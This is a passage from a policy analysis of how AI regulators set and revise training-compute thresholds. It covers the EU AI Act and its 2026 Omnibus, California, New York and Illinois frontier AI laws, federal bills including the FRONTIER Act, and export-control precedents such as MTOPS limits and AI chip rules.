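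The working paper for the consultation had suggested 10^22, a tenth of the final number, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. Officials then noticed that their examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and nonprofits, which they did not think the Act should cover. The consultation opened on 22 April 2025, and the Commission approved the guidelines on 18 July, less than three months later.

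The test also allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only plays chess is outside the definition even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model is inside it even if it took less than 10^23. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and may use benchmarks in future. This flexibility depends on the guidelines not being binding. The Commission uses them to explain how it intends to enforce the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

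The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

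The one-third rule is easy to apply, but it may miss the modifications that matter most. DeepSeek's later training for R1 took about a quarter as much compute as the pretraining. If another company had done the same training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have turned an ordinary language model into a leading reasoning model while staying below the one-third threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties when it drafted the rule. The rule was designed for a future with much larger modifications. The Commission describes it as "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change.

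The second instrument is the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out measures for meeting the Act's duties. The duties are general. For example, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with "state-of-the-art tools", and the Code details what this involves, including how to consider a model's ability to act autonomously. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in some other adequate way. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

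This division of labour is sensible, because tests for AI models quickly become outdated and experts can redraft a code without asking the Parliament. But the Code, which the Act called for by 2 May 2025, did not appear until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so applying it to them depends on interpreting its existing rules. The Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply, though it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Meyers and colleagues object that agents fit neither set of rules neatly, because much of the risk depends on what the people deploying them allow them to do. The two positions are compatible. The Commission is probably right that the Act covers agents, while Meyers and colleagues are describing a problem with the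 duties it imposes, which a broad definition doesn't solve.

### The unfinished revision of the 10^25 threshold

When the duties began in August 2025, pressure to change the main threshold was already public. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. They had an obvious interest, since Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed the French company Mistral among the companies the rules would affect. But experts without that interest, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider programme for simplifying EU digital rules.

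In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommended a threshold of 10^26 and twice-yearly reviews to keep it current. In each review, officials would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how far better methods have reduced the compute they need. The study came from a pool of 15 outside experts whom the centre consulted from September 2024 to June 2025, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

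Each review would set the threshold for the months ahead. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for roughly a doubling. Officials would also publish the range in which they expect later thresholds to fall, so that companies planning training runs would know what to expect. An emergency procedure would deal with sudden breakthroughs. Lowering the threshold would be a last resort because it would also cover many older models. Erben and colleagues would rather use other legal powers to deal with efficient small models.

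If the threshold had started at 10^26 in October 2025 and grown at that rate, it would have reached between 4 and 5 × 10^26 a year later, 40 to 50 times the figure in force. The study also shows why officials might want regular reviews, because its projections of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be much help in deciding how many inspectors to hire.

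The plan has weaknesses, some of which Erben and colleagues acknowledge. If companies know when a review is due, they can time their projects around it or disclose information selectively to influence the result. Partly for this reason, the study leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, though this would require more staff and its decisions could surprise companies. The plan also conflicts with Article 97, whose objection period of three to six months would take up at least half of the time between reviews, and possibly all of it. A single delegated act containing a schedule of future thresholds would avoid this, if the Commission's lawyers concluded that Article 51 permits such a schedule.

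In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The first item on the list was a measure setting out how the Commission would conduct investigations and impose fines, which officials had been drafting since at least December 2025, when Bertuzzi reported on it. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which is odd because better criteria would be the main alternative to relying on the threshold.

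A review does not oblige the Commission to change anything. In April 2026, four months before the Commission could begin fining companies, Bertuzzi reported that it had still not committed to an update.

Nothing published since then indicates that the Commission has changed the threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones between 2025 and 2028, none of which is a new threshold. If the Commission had adopted a delegated act after that date, the three-month objection period would still have been running in early December, so the act could have taken effect only if the Parliament and the Council had both waived their right to object. The threshold was therefore almost certainly still 10^25 FLOP, three years after negotiators agreed on it.

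### What the EU did revise in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

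One reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets out requirements for providers of high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping records, in fairly general terms. European standards bodies then write detailed specifications, called harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act's final text, the Commission requested these standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and the European Parliament lists the rest as still under development. By then, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, and it refers companies to the Code of Practice.

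This delay arose because companies were going to have to meet the requirements without the technical detail that was supposed to explain how. It had little to do with AI changing faster than the rules. The job-screening software that the drafters had in mind in 2021 still exists, and the requirements for it still make sense. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU only gained time. That seems a fair description of the postponement, since a later date does not make a requirement any clearer.

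The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026 as the date the EU adopted the Omnibus, but the law's own text records that the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June, and the signature is dated 8 July. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. Without it, the first high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August.

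The Omnibus did respond to a change in technology in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament and the Council cite the spread of "nudification" apps since they adopted the original Act. The Commission's summary of its November 2025 proposal does not mention such a ban. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the proposal, which apparently did not include it.

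The ban's wording may also last. It prohibits providers from offering a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The text gives examples of safeguards but doesn't prescribe any, and the standard for judging them is the state of the art. Like a rule that sets a stopping distance for cars, the ban lets engineers improve their methods without an amendment to the law.

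### Slow procedure or unwillingness to decide?

Slow procedure explains the late standards well. Committees of outside experts had to agree on dozens of technical questions, and the Commission could set them deadlines but could not write the standards for them.

Slow procedure is a poor explanation for the lack of change to the threshold. If the Commission had published a draft delegated act in September 2025, when it planned to brief member states, it could have adopted the act three months later, about as long as the July guidelines took from consultation to approval. The objection period would then have ended in March 2026, or in June with the full extension, before enforcement began in August. The EU also amended the Act itself during this period, through the Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published its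 proposal on 19 November 2025, and the law was in force on 27 July 2026. That ordinary legislative procedure took just over eight months, while the supposedly faster procedure for the threshold produced nothing in well over a year.

Staff shortages could explain some of the delay, since the same officials had to prepare for enforcement. But changing one number takes much less drafting than the guidelines did, and the Joint Research Centre had already paid for the analysis. More likely, the Commission has not decided whether the threshold should follow the leading models or cover a fixed level of danger, a question that Erben and colleagues had put to officials. Raising the threshold would also look like a concession to France, Germany and their AI companies, and might be hard to defend in a year when a new model had proved able to build cyberattacks unaided. The Commission has not published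 its reasons for waiting, so these motives are inferred.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the threshold unchanged. Companies plan large training runs months in advance, and frequent changes may alter their duties partway through. A threshold that is too low also does less harm than one that is too high, because a provider can contest its classification, but officials may not hear about a model that the threshold misses. An agency in its first months of enforcement might reasonably err on the low side and wait for a year of notifications before choosing a new threshold.

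This argument would be stronger if the EU had followed it elsewhere. It postponed the high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to apply, after careful companies had already spent money preparing for them. An unchanged threshold also provides little certainty when governments, experts and the Commission's own list of priorities suggest that it may change. A company training a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 knows that it has to notify the Commission, but cannot know whether the resulting duties will still apply when training ends. The Commission could have settled that by announcing that it would keep the 10^25 threshold until a stated date, and explaining why.

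## How do American frontier AI laws and bills set and revise their thresholds?

American lawmakers have mostly avoided giving anyone the power to change a compute threshold, which the European Commission has but has not used. In 2024 and 2025, California's legislators tried three ways of keeping a threshold current without passing a new statute, but none became law. The main bill in Congress would let a federal official raise the threshold but not lower it.

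### Three failed attempts in California

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to keep that definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 FLOP. Presidents can issue and revoke such orders without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked this one before the Commerce Department had finished writing the reporting rule.

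California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version would also have covered a model trained with less compute if its developer expected it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. In principle, this would have accounted for more efficient training methods without anyone having to lower the threshold. But no model reached 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so developers would have had to guess how well such a model would have performed.

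The version the legislature passed dropped this clause. It added a $100 million training-cost threshold, and from 2027 a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the complaint that the bill would affect work away from the frontier while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

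Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). The bill at first let the state's Attorney General adjust who counted as a covered developer, but its sponsors removed that power, among other provisions, to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The law keeps only an advisory process for revising its definitions, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends each year from 2027 whether the legislature should update them.

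New York's law began differently from California's but ended up much the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders on changes that they would pass as a separate bill. According to the accounting firm KPMG, these changes, known in New York as "chapter amendments", aligned many of the Act's provisions with California's. Illinois legislators sent their own bill, SB 315, to their governor on 26 June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the other two laws.

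| Instrument | Compute line (FLOP) | Cost or revenue test | Who may change the line, and how | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Secretary of Commerce, by updating the technical conditions | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024), as passed | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, by regulation from 2027 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
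| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, by statute, with yearly advice from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature, by statute | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature, by statute | Enacted |
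| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (2026) | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | An Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation, upwards only | In House committees |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | 10^25 | In the framework behind it, yearly AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Apparently only Congress | Anthropic has circulated it; no member has introduced it |

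The threshold in most rows of the table is still the 10^26 FLOP set in Biden's October 2023 executive order. When he signed it, GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount of training compute. By the time Illinois legislators voted, Grok 4 had used about five times the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states laboratories, and finds that the more demanding bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. On compute, though, most states have tried the same threshold. Copying another state's figure spares companies a second calculation, but it also means that the figure goes out of date at the same time in every state that uses it.

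Some federal measures set no numerical threshold. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would cover models based on their capabilities, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would give the government access to these models for security testing but no power to stop a release. The White House's programme, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary, and companies may submit a model up to 30 days before its planned release.

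### How long does each route take?

A state can pass a new statute quickly when the politics are favourable. California went from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 in twelve months. New York's legislators introduced their amendments on 6 January 2026, weeks after Hochul signed the original bill, because both sides had already agreed on their content. Neither case involved correcting an outdated threshold, and legislators had good reason to pay attention in both. No one yet knows how quickly a state could revise a frontier AI law that has been in force without controversy for five years.

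California's annual recommendation removes one source of delay by requiring someone to look at the definitions every year, but it doesn't shorten the later stages. The legislature normally finishes its work in September, and ordinary statutes take effect the following January. If the Department of Technology recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators accept it in their first session, it will apply from January 2028. By then, the largest training runs will have grown about fivefold at the recent rate. If legislators take two sessions, the runs will have grown about 25-fold. An urgency measure would take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

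LawAI, a legal research institute, advised a California working group on how to keep thresholds up to date. It recommended periodic reviews, a statement of the law's purpose, and an official with the authority, information and expertise to make updates. California's law provides for periodic reviews but gives the reviewer no authority to make changes.

Federal agencies can change a rule without asking Congress, through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final text. This is usually slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined sixteen rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The FAA's drone identification rule also took about four years, although only one of those years fell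 between the published proposal and the final rule.

Companies and others harmed by a final rule can then ask a court to set it aside by arguing that the agency reasoned badly or exceeded its powers. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that applies old statutory language to new technology can less easily predict how a court will rule.

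An agency faces more legal risk when it lowers an AI threshold than when it raises one. Raising a threshold relieves companies of duties, so they have little reason to sue, and a safety group that objects may struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. Lowering a threshold, or adding to the duties of companies already above it, gives well-funded companies both a motive and a legal basis to sue. An agency that fears litigation will therefore find it easier to loosen the rules than to tighten them, even if its statute allows both.

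### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would write this imbalance into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Obernolte said Congress "must ensure our regulatory framework keeps pace without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

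The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may raise the compute line and the revenue and spending tests by regulation. The procedure has four steps:

1. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary reviews the thresholds and publishes a decision on whether to raise them.
2. If an increase is justified, the Under Secretary proposes it and takes public comments.
3. The Under Secretary publishes the final rule.
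4. The new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days later, and only for duties that arise from then on.

If the second and third steps together take a year, as they did for the drone rule, a higher threshold would come eighteen months after the proposal. By then, at fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs would be about eleven times larger. A change that occurs just after one review could go uncorrected for three and a half years. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by setting a threshold that allows for future growth, and nothing in the wording seems to prevent that.

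The bill has more difficulty covering efficient models. It requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting thresholds. These advances are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. The Under Secretary could cite them as a reason to leave the threshold unchanged but could not lower it to keep covering a dangerous ability. Because the bill defines a frontier model by compute alone, a model below the threshold would not count as one even if it had that ability.

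One argument for the restriction is that lowering the threshold would impose duties on companies that Congress never chose to cover, and many legislators think only Congress should do that. Lori Trahan's office (2026) calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow", presumably to reassure. Erben and colleagues also saw lowering the EU's threshold as a last resort, but the European Commission can designate individual models below it.

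The duties in the FRONTIER Act are easier to revise than its trigger. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, review them every year and tighten them if necessary. The largest developers would also need an assessment from a licensed outside evaluator. Evaluators applying for a licence would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with new models, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. This division of work is sensible, given how quickly METR's task suites became outdated. The timetable is the weak point, because the bill gives an office that does not yet exist 180 days for each of three sets of regulations.

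Legislators can evidently revise a threshold within weeks while it is still a draft. The bill came from a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, whose top tier began at $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Seven weeks later, the top tier began at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

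The text also has drafting errors. The copy on Trahan's website prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The clause on raising thresholds refers to lettered subsections of a section whose definitions are numbered. A judge would probably see what Congress meant, and part of a committee's job is to catch such errors. But if one remained in an enacted statute, it would take another statute or a lawsuit to resolve, whereas an agency could correct its own regulation.

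### Would a 10^25 line sweep in startups?

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that the resulting costs could give the best-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals.

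This criticism is fair to the compute threshold taken alone, which is the EU's figure from 2023 and which dozens of models have already passed. But the criticism leaves out the bill's background. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would apply only to a developer that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta as meeting both the compute and size tests. Anthony Cimino, who runs federal affairs at Anthropic, called the leaked bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).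 If the bill kept the size test, a startup below both dollar thresholds would be exempt no matter how much compute it used.

Sacks is right that the thresholds could eventually cover more companies, because dollar figures go out of date too. A company with $20 million of AI revenue that triples its sales every year passes $500 million in the third year. Training at 10^25 FLOP already costs only tens of millions of dollars, and that cost is falling. In several years, an ordinary software company with a successful AI product could meet both the revenue and compute tests without being near the frontier. Such a company is hardly a startup, though, so "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration.

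Raising the thresholds from time to time could prevent this, so the power to adjust them matters more than whether the compute threshold starts at 10^25 or 10^26. The draft looks weak on this point. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim worries that only Congress could strengthen the rules. If the compute threshold is equally rigid, only Congress could raise it to spare the companies that Sacks wants to protect.

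Cimino's statement answered four main criticisms, on preemption, the blocking of models, the level of harm that justifies intervention, and updates, but it did not address the compute threshold separately. The best defence of a 10^25 threshold is in Anthropic's June framework, which notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, starting at 10^25 instead of 10^26 gives about two extra years before an equally capable model falls below the threshold. If it falls sixfold, the gain is about fifteen months. Combining a low compute threshold with a size test is a reasonable way to gain that time, but it does not address a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

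### What would preemption do to the speed of revision?

According to Hashim, both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that federal law would override them. They would leave state laws on matters such as child safety in place. President Trump had already tried to restrain the states in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which threatened to withhold federal money. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the order helped roll back or narrow legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop the three frontier laws.

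Supporters of preemption mostly cite cost and consistency. In *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, John Dearie, who heads an entrepreneurs' group with Meta and Amazon on its corporate advisory council, warns of complexity and confusion. OpenAI similarly complained of "fragmented oversight" when it objected to a Massachusetts bill, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports. OpenAI would prefer that Congress write the recent state laws into federal law, an approach Khan (2026) describes as "reverse federalism".

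Another argument for a federal threshold is that it could be revised faster. A company can rarely withhold a model from a single state, so in practice it has to obey the strictest state law. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and Illinois did not, the Illinois threshold would still apply to almost everyone. Companies would therefore remain bound by an outdated threshold until the last state that has one relaxed it, whereas a federal agency would need to act only once.

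A single large state can tighten the rules for the whole country. About nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53, Illinois took the transparency rules of California and New York and added compulsory outside audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that the longer Congress waits, the more states will raise the standard that a federal law has to meet. Preemption would stop them from doing so. Brendan Steinhauser, a critic of the June draft, told Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". Hashim quotes Nat Purser, of the AI auditing organisation AVERI, as saying that Congress should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

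Cimino answers that preemption should be narrow and that it is a normal feature of American law, citing the Atomic Energy Act among other examples. Some members of Congress also have "deep reservations" about any bill that does not constrain the states, so a bill without preemption might never pass. LawAI gives this political reading some support. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan agreed after seeing what Claude Mythos could do in cybersecurity. But the deal can also lose votes. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the leak, Anthropic admitted its own preemption wording was "not precise enough" and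 promised to rewrite it.

The states' record suggests that preemption would do little to slow changes to thresholds, since no state has changed the 10^26 figure, but would considerably slow changes to duties, where states have acted faster than Congress. Whether a federal law makes up for this depends on what it allows its agency to do. The FRONTIER Act offers yearly revision of the framework requirements in exchange for preemption, which is fair if the Under Secretary carries out the revisions. The European Commission's handling of its own threshold gives some reason to doubt that this would happen. Anthropic's leaked draft would have stopped states from revising their rules without giving a federal agency the power to revise rules in their place.

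Another option is a temporary freeze. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model statute, combines transparency duties with a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The end date would at least force Congress to revisit the issue. But at recent rates, the largest training runs grow 125-fold in three years, so legislators would have to apply what they learned to very different models.

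LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by September. According to Semafor, a group of senators including Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar was drafting a separate bill on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks at that time. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The new version could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it.

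## How quickly have other technical limits been revised?

The Commerce Department, which would administer the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, has handled a limit on computing power before. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia, and it raised that limit nearly a thousandfold in about ten years. Governments have also had to revise technical limits in later US controls on AI chips, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

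### Fast computers, 1992–2006

Computers that forecast the weather can also help design missiles and simulate nuclear explosions. American officials therefore rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required exporters to get a licence for any machine above a set rating. This is the closest precedent for a compute threshold, because officials used computing power as a proxy for danger and the limit kept looking low as chips improved.

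The figures in the table come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. From 1996 on, they are the limits for China, Russia and similar destinations, and where military buyers faced a lower limit, the table gives the civilian one.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
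| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

On average the limit doubled about once a year, but it did not change for three and a half years after January 1996 and then changed five times in thirty months. The largest AI training runs, growing fivefold a year, would match the limit's thousandfold increase in a little over four years.

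The president could change the limit without a vote in Congress, but a 1997 law required him to send Congress a report on whether foreign companies sold equally fast computers, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling computers above a separate speed level. Increases to that level took effect only after a delay, which in 2000 was 180 days, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report. So in late 2000 a company could sell China a 20,000-MTOPS computer without a licence only if it gave notice and no government department objected within ten days.

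Congress's auditors thought the reports were poor. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, which the administration had justified by naming ten companies that would be selling such machines by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The process had started with a letter from an industry coalition, and Commerce officials did not formally study the market because, they said, industry had already made its case informally.

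Defense Department officials told GAO that they had chosen the 190,000 MTOPS limit based on the market and on what the government could realistically control. They had not worked out what a buyer could do with a computer of that speed. Yet a 2001 government study had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapon designers. The government in effect followed the market, although the law required it to assess the danger as well.

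There was a decent argument for raising the limit, because buyers could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000. The State Department concluded that nobody could control fast computers effectively any more. But a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster could not do everything a single fast machine could, and experts told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Foreign competition was a weaker reason, at least early on. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a September 1998 report, found that China, Russia and India could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Clustering would probably have made the limit ineffective eventually, but the administration never did the analysis that could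 have shown when.

### Why did it take ten years to replace MTOPS?

A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments had already concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. The formula counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap chips did in large quantities to play video and sound, so it could overstate an ordinary computer's scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more to weapons laboratories.

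The remedy came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by type of processor:

*APP* = 0.9 × *V* + 0.3 × *S*

*APP* is the adjusted peak performance in "weighted teraflops". *V* is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors and *S* is that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations a second. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a cluster of ordinary chips reached it at 2.5 trillion.

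Officials had changed the number seven times in eight years, but they needed more than ten to change the unit. One obstacle was the law, which referred to the old measure. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that only Congress could replace it, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. (The government eventually made the switch by sending Congress the report that the 1997 law required for any change of level, so the legal obstacle may have been smaller than Commerce thought.)

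Another obstacle was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinates export controls by consensus. The United States had raised its own limit without waiting for the group, whose other members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in 2002. It waited to adopt the new formula until the other members agreed to it in December 2005.

Nobody had an obviously better measure than MTOPS. Commerce's technical advisers examined three alternatives, and GAO found that none solved the problem of clusters. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some people defended MTOPS by arguing that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. Heim and Koessler defend training compute in much the same way today.

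The 2006 change was another large relaxation. Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions since 2002, and 28 of them would have needed no licence under the new limit, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). GAO again found the justification inadequate. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for anyone to list every military use.

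Some numbers in the same regulations hardly changed. In 2006 the Bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500-MTOPS figure in a section on licence processing while raising the main limit. A separate anti-terrorism control began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s, even though new desktop computers had reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

The precedent fits AI less well in one respect. A computer rated at 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 had the same rating in 2002, so officials who wanted to follow the market only ever had to raise the limit. But the same 10^25 FLOP of training produces a more capable model each year, which gives AI regulators a reason to lower their limits.

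### AI chips since October 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau restricted sales to China of chips that reached two thresholds, one for calculation speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the threshold of 600. Nvidia later offered the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100.

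The Bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. It kept a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 handling 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The threshold was 4,800, so slowing the connections no longer helped companies avoid the restrictions. The revision also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop companies from building a powerful system out of many small chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that exporters now had to notify the government about some chips just below the threshold, and that the press expected further updates at least once a year.

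Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, but it reads from memory faster than an H100, which makes it good at inference, or running trained models. The Bureau's measure suited training better than inference, and inference was becoming more important. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later.

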